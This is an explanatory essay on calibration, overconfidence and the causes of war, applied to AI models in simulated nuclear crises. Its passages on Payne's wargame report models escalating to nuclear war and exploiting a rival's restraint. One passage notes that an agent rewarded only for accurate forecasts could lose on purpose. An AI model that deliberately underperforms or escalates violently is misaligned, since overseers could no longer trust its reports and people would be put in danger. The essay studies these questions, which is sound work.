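# Do AI models judge their own strategic strength correctly, and does misjudging it lead to escalation?

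## What it means to judge one's own strategic strength correctly

A strategic self-assessment is a party's estimate of its own chance of winning a contest. Governments make such estimates before wars, litigants before trials, and poker players before calling a bet. Language models now make them too, when researchers have them play out simulated crises. Defence ministries are already exploring AI as an aid to human judgment in real crises, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). This raises the questions of whether the models' estimates are accurate and whether inaccurate ones lead the models to fight when they would have done better to settle.

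A state that disputes a province with its neighbour can attack, accept a division the neighbour has offered, or give the province up. Suppose the whole province is worth 100 to the state, the offer is worth 30, and fighting subtracts 30 whether it wins or loses. If *p* is its chance of victory, attacking yields 100*p* − 30 on average, which beats the offer only when *p* is above 60%. If the state puts its chance at 70% when it is really 50%, it attacks, choosing a war worth 20 over a settlement worth 30. Its only mistake is overestimating its chance of victory. The state's relative strength is its real chance against this neighbour under these conditions, and its self-assessment is the 70% estimate.

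A language-model agent can play the part of the state. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. It becomes an agent when other software turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it over many steps. The agents that Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary tested in *Blind Spots* (2026) run commands and write code on a computer until they finish a task or fail at it. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions for opposing sides and rules determine the consequences. In Payne's wargame, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced) played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about thirty options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and territory shifted towards whichever side had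 escalated further.

### Calibration and discrimination

A side with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten, so checking its judgment takes many estimates, not one defeat. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to contests that end in victory than to those that end in defeat. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a forecaster that gives nearly the same answer every time can be calibrated and useless. For example, a state that wins half its wars and estimates a 50% chance before each one is calibrated, but its estimates don't help it decide which wars to avoid.

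Four measures recur in the research.

- **Overconfidence** is the mean stated probability minus the success rate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, use it in this form. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in it.
- **Expected calibration error** avoids the cancelling. One sorts the estimates into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between mean probability and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, square the gaps; the example below takes their absolute size, which is more usual.
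- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower is better.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen win had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen loss, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

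Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score gives an agent a reason to report the probability it believes. If the real chance is *p* and the agent states *q*, its expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, at *q* = *p*.

Suppose an agent gives itself a 70% chance of winning before each of 100 contests and wins 50. It is overconfident by 20 points. Each win adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to its Brier total and each loss adds 0.7² = 0.49, so its mean Brier score is 0.29. If it had always said 50%, it would have scored 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the 20-point error squared. The agent's AUROC is 0.5 because it never varies its answer.

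Another agent estimates its chance of winning at 90% before half of the contests and wins 40 of them. Before the other half, it estimates 50% and wins 10. Its average estimate is also 70%, and it also wins 50 contests in total. The last column of the table shows what each agent would earn per contest in the dispute over the province if it attacked whenever its estimate was above 60% and otherwise took the offer.

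| What the agent says | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 points | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Always 70% | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 90% or 50% | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 40 |

The agent that varies its answer is, on average, exactly as overconfident as the one that always says 70%. Yet it earns more than the agent with no calibration error, because it mostly attacks when attacking is the better choice. Average overconfidence alone therefore doesn't show how much harm the overconfidence does. The harm also depends on the threshold for attacking. If the neighbour had offered only 15, the threshold would have been 45%, and all three agents would have attacked every time.

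The timing of an estimate also matters, because only one made in advance can inform a decision to attack. Barkan and colleagues separate confidence stated in advance from confidence stated after a model has produced an answer, and most earlier work on language models measured the second kind. Suvarna and colleagues also asked for estimates before any action, but their results show that a single estimate is weak evidence of ability. On one of their computer tasks, two models each gave themselves 88%, and one then solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, the other in none.

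### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that are commonly called overconfidence: overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Suppose two air forces have ten squadrons each. One commander expects to get 8 of her squadrons into the air and the enemy to get 6, but she gets 5 and the enemy gets 7. She has overestimated her own force by 3. Her overplacement is the advantage she expected minus the one she had, or (8 − 6) − (5 − 7) = 4. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. If she regularly gives ranges that she is 90% certain contain the true number, but only 70% of them do, her ranges are too narrow, whether or not they are centred in the right place.

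These errors don't always occur together. If she had expected 8 squadrons of her own and 10 of the enemy's, when each side could fly only 5, she would have overestimated herself by 3 but underplaced herself by 2. She would have been too timid, because winning depends on the difference between the two forces.

Moore and Healy found this pattern in an experiment with 82 students, who took 18 ten-question quizzes and estimated their own scores and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average but underplaced themselves by 1.36. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points but overplaced themselves by 0.48. Moore and Healy propose that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they pull both estimates towards what they had expected, and pull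 the estimate for others further. After a hard quiz, they therefore overestimate both scores, especially the other person's. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, as the ranges in which students had about 90% confidence contained the true score 73% of the time.

Moore and Healy cite an older result that comes closer to a contest. Students about to compete against a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of winning. Ties aside, one of any two contestants has to win, so the average should have been near 50%. The concern in theories of war is mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%. In this quiz, a hard subject was enough to produce mutual pessimism instead.

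When a language model gives only a probability of winning, overestimation and overprecision cannot be told apart, because being too sure of success is both at once. Moore and Healy make this point about single quiz questions. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask for a range of outcomes and their probabilities, such as how likely the model thinks it is to end with each amount of territory. Measures of overplacement also depend on whom the model is compared with. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured overplacement in three models, but they compared each model with a role, such as an expert or a layman, that they had asked the same model to play. Their formula also subtracts in the reverse order from Moore and Healy's, so a positive score means the model overrates the other party.

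It is also unsafe to assume that a measurement from one task holds for another. Li (2024) found that neither overestimation nor overplacement in people was stable across forecasting baseball, solving abstract puzzles and guessing weights. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how it is measured.

### Why a contest is harder to score than a quiz

A quiz answer is right or wrong whoever else is in the room. Relative strength belongs to a pairing, and to the rules under which the pair meets. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 three times out of three. In the games with a deadline it lost three out of three. An estimate of 50% before each game would have been perfectly calibrated over the six and badly wrong in both settings. (Six games are very few, and the deadlines came bundled with particular scenarios, so the story changed along with the rules.)

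Opponents also learn, and they can exploit what others have learned about them. In a few of the same games, a model inferred that its rival would stay restrained because it had been restrained for a long time, and lost when the rival stopped holding back. A track record is therefore less reliable for predicting an opponent who knows you are using it than for predicting how someone will do on a quiz.

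Data will also be missing if an agent attacks only when it is confident, because no one sees how its other contests would have gone. The agent in the table whose estimates are always 90% or 50% would fight only the 50 contests it rated at 90%, and win 40 of them. An observer who saw only those wars would put its overconfidence at 10 points instead of 20. Historians have no way to recover the missing outcomes, but experimenters can make the agents play every contest to the end, whatever they would have chosen.

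An agent may also have reasons to misreport its strength. A weak side may claim to be strong to deter an attack, and a strong side may feign weakness to invite one. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) kept each debater's bet on its own victory private to remove the motive to bluff. Paying people for accuracy helps, but it creates a loophole. Moore and Healy paid students using a scoring rule related to the Brier score, so a student could predict a score of zero and then answer every question wrong. They closed the loophole by making good quiz results worth far more than good predictions. An agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts could likewise forecast defeat and then lose on purpose.

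Contests allow one check for overconfidence that quizzes don't. If one side must win and the other lose, their real chances of winning add up to 100%, so Prasad and Nguyen could look for overconfidence without relying on a judge to decide who had won. A single contest may not be enough when the sides know different things, because two well-calibrated opponents who each have favourable private information can both reasonably estimate a 60% chance of winning. Over many contests, though, the average estimates of well-calibrated opponents must add up to 100%. If the averages add up to more, at least one side is overconfident, but we can't tell which from the sum alone.

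### Four estimates that are easy to confuse

An agent in a conflict may estimate its chance of winning, the opponent's next move, the opponent's hidden state (such as its cards, forces or resolve), or its own skill at forecasting. It can get some of these right and others wrong. A poker player may correctly predict that her opponent will raise, but mistake a strong hand for a bluff and so greatly overestimate her chance of winning. She may also know that she doesn't read people very well and still call the bet.

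Studies of language models differ in which of these they measure. Prasad and Nguyen asked models for their chance of winning. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) concerns beliefs in games with hidden information. Payne had each model, every turn, judge the opponent's credibility and resolve, rate its own ability to forecast, and then predict the opponent's next action with high, medium or low confidence. The signed difference between the predicted and actual actions, averaged over many turns, gives the model's forecast bias, which is its tendency to expect too much or too little aggression. Payne did not require the models to give a probability of winning. Payne writes that the models assess "their own strategic abilities" before they act, but these abilities are forecasting, judging honesty and reasoning about their own reasoning, so a model could rate them all accurately without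 knowing that it was about to lose.

### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold considered significant by at least one participant. By this definition, more violence is not always escalation. During the Second World War, American submarines gradually destroyed Japan's merchant shipping without any single sinking changing the terms of the war, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did change them. A simulation needs a definition that is easier to score. Payne ranked the available actions on a ladder beforehand, but showed the models only verbal descriptions, without the rung numbers. In such games, and in the sections that follow, escalation means moving to a more violent or coercive action than those taken so far.

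Not all escalation could come from misjudging one's own strength. *Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes deliberate escalation, which a side chooses in order to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal, from inadvertent escalation, in which a side does something it considers ordinary but the enemy does not. A wrong estimate of the chance of winning can contribute directly to deliberate escalation. Inadvertent escalation starts from a mistake about the enemy's thresholds, which are part of its hidden state. Accidental escalation, such as bombing the wrong target, involves no estimate at all. In Payne's simulation, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally landing one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident after choosing a lower rung. Anyone who counts only the rungs a model reached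 will therefore attribute some accidents to its judgment.

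## The view that overconfidence causes war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats that sentence as the standard statement of this view. If two governments agree about which is stronger, the weaker one gives way without a fight, but if each thinks it is the stronger, neither gives way. Blainey studied three centuries of wars and found that leaders were typically optimistic when they started them, according to a Hoover Institution review of the book. He concluded that war is highly likely when two nations disagree over something vital and both expect to win easily, and unlikely when neither is confident or both expect victory to take years. Fighting then settles the disagreement about strength by showing both sides who is stronger,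 which allows peace to return.

The Hoover Institution review lists seven things that Blainey thought went into a government's estimate of relative strength. They include the force a state can bring to bear where the fighting will happen, guesses about what outside nations will do, the unity of each side at home, memories of the last war, and the character of the opposing leaders. Governments had plenty of room for error because, although they could count their own battleships, they had to guess at most of the other factors.

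### The puzzle of costly wars

Disagreement alone doesn't obviously explain a war, because even a state that expects to win would save something by not fighting. Fearon, a political scientist, illustrates this with two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The puzzle is why they would ever spend a combined $40 on fighting when they could agree on a split for nothing.

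The puzzle also applies to the dispute over the province. The state that overestimated its chance of victory at 70% attacked because its neighbour offered only 30. It expected war to be worth 40, so an offer of 45 would have kept the peace. Suppose the neighbour faced the same costs and correctly put its own chance at 50%. It expected 20 from a war, so it would have given up anything less than 80 to avoid one. Both sides would have preferred any deal that gave the state between 40 and 80, so overconfidence that only made the state refuse 30 doesn't explain why two states that were free to bargain would fight.

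### When overconfidence rules out a settlement

Suppose A and B dispute a good that is worth 1 to each and can be divided in any proportion. A estimates its chance of winning a war at *pA*, and B estimates its own at *pB*. They expect the war to reduce their payoffs by *cA* and *cB*, and each cares only about its average payoff. A settlement gives A a share *x* and B the remaining 1 − *x*.

- A expects *pA* − *cA* from war, so it accepts a settlement only if *x* ≥ *pA* − *cA*.
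- B expects *pB* − *cB*, so it accepts only if 1 − *x* ≥ *pB* − *cB*, which is the same as *x* ≤ 1 − *pB* + *cB*.

A share that satisfies both exists only if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one, that is, if *pA* − *cA* ≤ 1 − *pB* + *cB*. Rearranged, the condition is

*pA* + *pB* − 1 ≤ *cA* + *cB*.

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates sum to more than 100%, which measures mutual optimism. The right side is the total cost of fighting. The shares between the two limits make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is the total cost minus the excess on the left side. If both estimates are accurate, the excess is zero and a settlement always exists, however unequal the two sides are, though the weaker one gets a smaller share.

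The table works through some examples in which war costs each side 0.1.

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Excess over 100% | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Is a settlement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes, with 0.2 to spare |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Yes, with 0.05 to spare |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.4 | No |
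| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.3 | Yes, with 0.05 to spare |

Assume throughout that each side's real chance of winning is 50%. If A estimates its own chance at 0.75 and B estimates its own at 0.5, only A is wrong, yet no settlement is possible. If they fight, each ends up with 0.4 on average, when an even split would have given it 0.5. One side's overconfidence is therefore enough to cause war, and it leaves the accurate side worse off too. In the bottom row, B underrates itself, which offsets A's overconfidence and makes a settlement possible again.

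A settlement can be impossible even when one side expects to lose. At these costs, estimates of 0.9 for A and 0.35 for B also rule one out. The sum of the estimates is what matters, which is why Kahneman, a psychologist, and Renshon, a political scientist, state the condition that way in a chapter quoted at length in the Econlib post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*. They write that wars generally occur when each side thinks it will probably win, or at least when the two estimates sum to more than 100%. They add that fewer wars would happen if leaders judged their chances realistically. The algebra is slightly less strict than their wording, because it still allows a settlement when the sum exceeds 100% by no more than the war would cost.

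The harm from a given amount of overconfidence therefore depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. With losses of 0.1 each, both sides can overrate themselves by 9 points and still find a settlement. With losses of 0.02 each, errors of 3 points rule one out. If overconfidence causes war, it should matter most in conflicts where these losses are small, and hardly at all in conflicts that both sides know would ruin them. Errors too small to rule out a settlement can still do harm, because they narrow the range of terms both sides would accept, and negotiators who are unsure of each other's limits can more easily miss a narrow range.

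### Why the disagreement would survive negotiation

Governments talk before they fight, so they could in principle compare their estimates, but Fearon gives three reasons why they might still disagree. Emotion may distort their judgment, as when leaders come to believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Each side may also know things the other doesn't, such as its own war plans or how long its public would tolerate casualties.

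Of these, Fearon accepts only private information as an explanation for fully rational leaders. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability. Fearon thinks even private information isn't sufficient, because a rational government knows that its rival also has secrets and should therefore distrust its own estimate. Both governments would gain by sharing what they know, but the incentive to bluff about their strength or hide it stops them. Fearon's other main explanation for war between rational states, the commitment problem, doesn't require them to disagree about strength.

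Blainey gave a psychological explanation for mutual optimism. He attributed it to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and blamed patriotic fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men, although Fearon points out that other scholars read him as a rationalist. The overconfidence view is strongest as a psychological explanation, because a government that is too sure of its estimate, an error called overprecision, will learn too little from what its rival says and does. When a rival it considers weak refuses to back down, it assumes the rival is bluffing, whereas a well-calibrated government would wonder what the rival knows. Negotiation then fails to bring the two sides' estimates together, even if neither side is hiding anything.

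The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, though. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian move against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little in Berlin. In Fearon's reading, Germany sensibly discounted them because Russia could have issued them even if it was bluffing. A psychologist could read the same cable as evidence that German leaders were unwilling to reconsider what they already believed.

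### The historical record

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits the bargaining condition unusually well. As Fearon recounts, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to 140%, with nearly all the optimism on Russia's side. There would have been room for a settlement only if the two sides' combined losses from war were at least 40% of what was at stake. Japan had made repeated offers over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar's government did not want a war in Asia, but it refused any real compromise because it assumed that a weaker Japan would have to accept less.

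The source of the optimism is less clear. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and knew how far a decade of reforms had improved its army, but it couldn't reveal this and expect to be believed. Fearon therefore treats the war as an example of private information. But he also cites a historian of the war, Ian Nish, who found that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and ignorance alone would have left them less certain.

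Johnson, in *Overconfidence and War* (2004), argues for the psychological explanation using four crises. He attributes leaders' errors to "positive illusions", people's tendency to exaggerate their own virtue, control over events and future prospects. In the First World War and the Vietnam War, he finds, leaders overestimated themselves, underestimated their adversaries and fought against unreasonable odds. In the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, where the illusions were weaker, leaders found a peaceful way out. Comparing wars with crises that ended peacefully is better than studying wars alone. Still, four crises that Johnson chose himself can show only that overconfidence and war occurred together, and the crises differed in many other ways, such as the presence of nuclear weapons in 1962 but not in 1914.

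Hindsight also makes the view hard to test, because the loser's expectations look foolish after a war. According to the Hoover Institution review, Blainey himself dismissed "miscalculation" as a cause of war because at least one side has misjudged its bargaining power on the eve of every war, and calling this miscalculation merely describes what happened. A useful test needs estimates recorded before the outcome was known. The Econlib post complains that Kahneman and Renshon concede that hindsight may colour their own judgment but do little to correct for it, and that they don't ask whether each bias on their list could also make leaders too reluctant to fight.

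Two studies of larger samples do not rely on a historian's impression of the leaders' mood. In one, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub inferred optimism from secret alliances. They estimated each state's chance of victory from an index of national power, adding in the allies that state knew about. Each state counts its own secret allies but not all of its rival's, so when secret alliances exist the two estimates add up to more than 100%. Bas and Schub found a relationship between this measure and conflict after allowing for other influences such as relative power and distance. Their result supports the bargaining condition but does not show that overconfidence is to blame, since states that reason perfectly from what they know would have the same conflicting estimates.

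Schub's *Are You Certain?* comes closer to the psychological claim. It measures how much certainty officials expressed in about 850 declassified memos and meeting records, covering 44 occasions between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies when the United States could have used force. On Schub's theory, certainty helps to keep the peace when the evidence justifies it, because a government that knows its opponent can make an offer the opponent will accept. When certainty exceeds the evidence, the government demands too much and raises the risk of a fight, as Schub's dissertation, *Certainty and War*, explains. Memos don't show whether an official's certainty was warranted, so Schub used two proxies. One was the involvement of the State Department, whose officials Schub argues know more about the opponent's politics and are less prone to overprecision. The other was the president's combat experience.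 Both changed the relationship between certainty and conflict, as the theory predicted. These results are observational and come from a few dozen crises, and presidents may have stopped consulting diplomats because they had already decided on war.

### Wargames and hypothetical crises

In a wargame study published in 2006, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues recorded the confidence of about 200 volunteers from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, before any fighting began. As Kahneman and Renshon describe the design, the volunteers first ranked themselves against the other players, then led fictional countries through six rounds. In each round they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. The experimenters paid them to take part and told them to expect a bonus for winning. No single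 strategy was best, so players could win without being warlike. Players generally expected to do better than they did, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident.

A later paper, *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), reports that the men in this wargame were overconfident about their chances and the women were not. It describes the link between overconfidence and attacks as an important step towards showing a cause. The timing helps, because players who rank themselves before the game can't be justifying attacks they have yet to make. But the experimenters did not manipulate players' confidence, so the link remains a correlation. A competitive temperament could make a player both expect to win and enjoy attacking. The link could also come from the scoring, if overconfidence is measured against final results. If attacking worsens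 a player's results, attackers will look more overconfident even if they had expected no more than anyone else.

For *Dead Certain*, Johnson and colleagues asked each of 130 men at a Californian university to imagine being the American president in three crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a socialist government in Latin America that had nationalised American companies. In each crisis, the men chose some form of concession, negotiation or military force, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. They chose negotiation in 56% of cases, force in 34% and concession in 10%.

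The more confident men chose more aggressive policies. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Without ties, the more confident of two men would also be the more aggressive about 60% of the time. The correlation appeared in the Afghan and Latin American crises but was not statistically significant in the hijacking. Much of the correlation reflected politics, as Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats. It nearly vanished within each party (0.04 and 0.05), although it was 0.33 among the 33 independents. Confidence still predicted aggression when the researchers controlled for how liberal or conservative the men were, but only marginally when they controlled for party.

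Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational, and that they measured confidence, not overconfidence, because a hypothetical raid has no outcome to compare with a forecast. They also asked about confidence after the choice, so people who had just ordered an attack may have talked themselves into believing it would work. They reply that this rationalisation should raise confidence in any choice, gentle or harsh. That is reasonable, but harsh choices may need more justification than gentle ones.

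A correlation like this would also appear if every estimate were accurate, because a well-calibrated state attacks only when its chance of winning is high enough to make war worthwhile. Johnson and colleagues consider a similar explanation, the cost hypothesis, which holds that people may want more assurance before choosing a costlier policy. They answer that concessions can be just as costly, and that the hypothesis can't explain why Republicans were more confident than Democrats who had made the same choice. Republicans were more confident in all but one of the comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap between the parties also doesn't explain why confidence and force went together. The wargame adds winners and losers, which let its designers see whose confidence was misplaced.

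### How overconfident officials are, and what training changes

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested people closer to decisions about war than students are: 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending advanced courses such as those of the US National War College. Between 2015 and 2023, they made 63,130 judgments about statements on military, political and economic affairs, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most concerned present facts, and some were forecasts.

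When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but their overconfidence more than cancelled the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. Overconfidence appeared in all nineteen groups, among both soldiers and civilians. It was more pronounced in forecasts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

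In one of Friedman's experiments, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such mirrored questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false, and that this may help to explain why both sides in a war expect to succeed. If officials in two rival states had the same bias when estimating their own chances of winning, their estimates would add up to 110% even without patriotism or wishful thinking. Under the bargaining condition, that 10-point excess would halve the bargaining range in a dispute where war costs each side 0.1. It would eliminate the range only if the total cost were below 0.1.

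Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence in a randomised trial. Before the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better with less certainty. Another 643 officials did not read this. The average Brier score was 0.274 in the trained group and 0.291 in the untrained group. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The trained group's answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the untrained group. Because the groups were assigned at random, the trial is evidence that a short warning makes officials better calibrated, at least for the length of a survey. However, the trained group did worse than a person who always answers 50%.

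The trial did not test whether better calibration would have made the officials more peaceful, because Friedman did not ask anyone to choose between war and a settlement. The surveys also measured quick intuitions, and careful staff work may remove overconfidence or even reverse it. Friedman cites an earlier study by Mandel and Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. But leaders don't always wait for staff work. Friedman's example is the George W. Bush administration, which gave little systematic thought to the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

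### From people to language models

One reason to expect the same link in language models is that they learn mostly from text written by people, which contains people's overconfidence. In one part of Friedman's surveys, officials answered in words, and nearly a third of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. A model that learns to imitate such writing learns to imitate its certainty. It could also learn that confident leaders attack, because if Blainey is right, histories describe many governments that went to war when they expected to win.

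Further training could add to the problem. Developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and if raters prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure. Automatic grading can have a similar effect. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. The Brier score would instead penalise a model for overstating its chance of being right.

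Neither argument is conclusive. A grading scheme that rewards guessing doesn't by itself reward overstating the odds, since a model could guess and still report that its chance of being right was 20%. And the histories of confident invasions also describe how they failed, so a model might learn caution from them. There is some direct evidence that models overrate their chances against each other, as in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. But the bargaining condition concerns the estimates that a party acts on when it decides whether to fight. It is natural to assume that people report these same estimates, but a model may not, because it may have learned to talk about victory from one part of its training and to choose its moves from another.

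## The view that escalation has other causes

Two governments can agree exactly on who would win a war and still fight it. Fearon describes two ways this can happen, though Blainey thought it very unlikely. A government may not know how much its rival is willing to suffer, or a deal that both prefer to war may collapse because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Judging their own strength better would not prevent either kind of war. If language models escalate for similar reasons, correcting their estimates of their own strength would not prevent most of the escalation.

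### Hidden resolve and the motive to bluff

Suppose a challenger and a defender dispute a territory worth 100, and both correctly put the challenger's chance of winning a war at 50%. War would cost the challenger 10, and it would cost the defender 10 if its public is resolute or 40 if its public is reluctant. Only the defender knows which. A resolute defender expects 40 from war, so it would give up as much as 60 to avoid war. A reluctant defender expects 10 and would give up as much as 90.

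If the challenger demands 60, it is sure to get it. If it demands 90, a reluctant defender accepts, but a resolute one fights a war worth 40 to the challenger. If the challenger knows that the two kinds of defender are equally common, demanding 90 yields an average of (90 + 40)/2 = 65. The challenger therefore demands 90, and half of these disputes end in war, even though both sides judged the military balance correctly.

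The challenger would learn nothing by asking the defender whether it is resolute, because a reluctant defender would save 30 by passing for a resolute one and so would give the same answer. Fearon argues that a claim of resolve is believable only when making it would do a bluffer more harm than good. Mobilising troops can meet this test, as can a public promise that would embarrass a leader who broke it. But these moves are convincing partly because they create a real risk of war.

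Governments can also have reason to hide their resolve. In July 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a sterner warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

A state may even choose a war it expects to lose. Fearon suggests that a small state such as Finland might fight the Soviet Union to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Someone who saw only the decision to fight could easily mistake it for overconfidence.

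### Deals that no one can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a province that will yield 100 in this decade and 100 in the next. Both agree that the declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance in the next decade. A war costs each side 20, and the winner keeps everything the province yields from then on.

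War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to the rising one. Both would prefer to share the province 65 to 35 in both decades, which would give them 130 and 70. But in the second decade, the declining state would expect only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 from fighting, so the rising state could demand the whole province and its rival would gain nothing by resisting. Even if the declining state receives the entire province for the first decade, peace is therefore worth at most 100 to it, so it attacks now to get the expected 120.

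The two sides' estimates add up to 100% in each decade, so there is no overconfidence to correct. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a future attack.

In his general version the dispute never ends, and each side values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. The declining state attacks when

δ*p₂* − *p₁* > *c*(1 − δ)²,

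where *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war, in units of what the province yields in one period. If δ is 0.9, the rising state's chance goes from 0.3 to 0.8, and the war costs a full period's yield, the left side is 0.42 and the right side 0.01. The declining state attacks, since war is worth 6 periods' yield to it and peace at most 1.9. The rising state could avoid this by giving away some of the sources of its new strength.

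The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon cites, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor exaggerated, such wars may be common enough to account for many cases that look like misjudgment.

A first-strike advantage creates another commitment problem. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, each would win 70% of the time if it attacked first, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Each then needs at least 60 to leave the other alone, but there is only 100 to share. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars, because the powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

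In this example, a researcher who asked each side for its chance of winning if it attacked first would get two correct answers that add up to 140%. A sum above 100% is a sign of overconfidence only if both estimates are for the same war, with the same side attacking first.

### Whether rational opponents can both be optimistic

In the rational version of the overconfidence view, neither side is biased, but private information makes both too optimistic to settle. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that this cannot happen between rational opponents, because each side learns from the other's willingness to fight.

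They illustrate the argument with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If Alice rolls a 4, the bet looks good, because three of Bob's possible numbers are lower and only two are higher. But Bob can make the same calculation and will bet only if he has at least a 4, in which case Alice can do no better than tie. She should therefore bet only on a 5 or a 6. The same is true for Bob, so a 5 is a bad bet too. If both bet only on a 6, they will always tie and lose the fee, so neither player ever bets.

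Two governments with secret reports on their own armies are in a similar position. If a rival is ready to fight, its report was probably good, and a government that takes this into account becomes less optimistic. Fey and Ramsay prove that at least one side will always prefer to settle if both sides start from the same beliefs before they receive their private information, both know when war is about to begin, and either can choose a settlement at the last moment.

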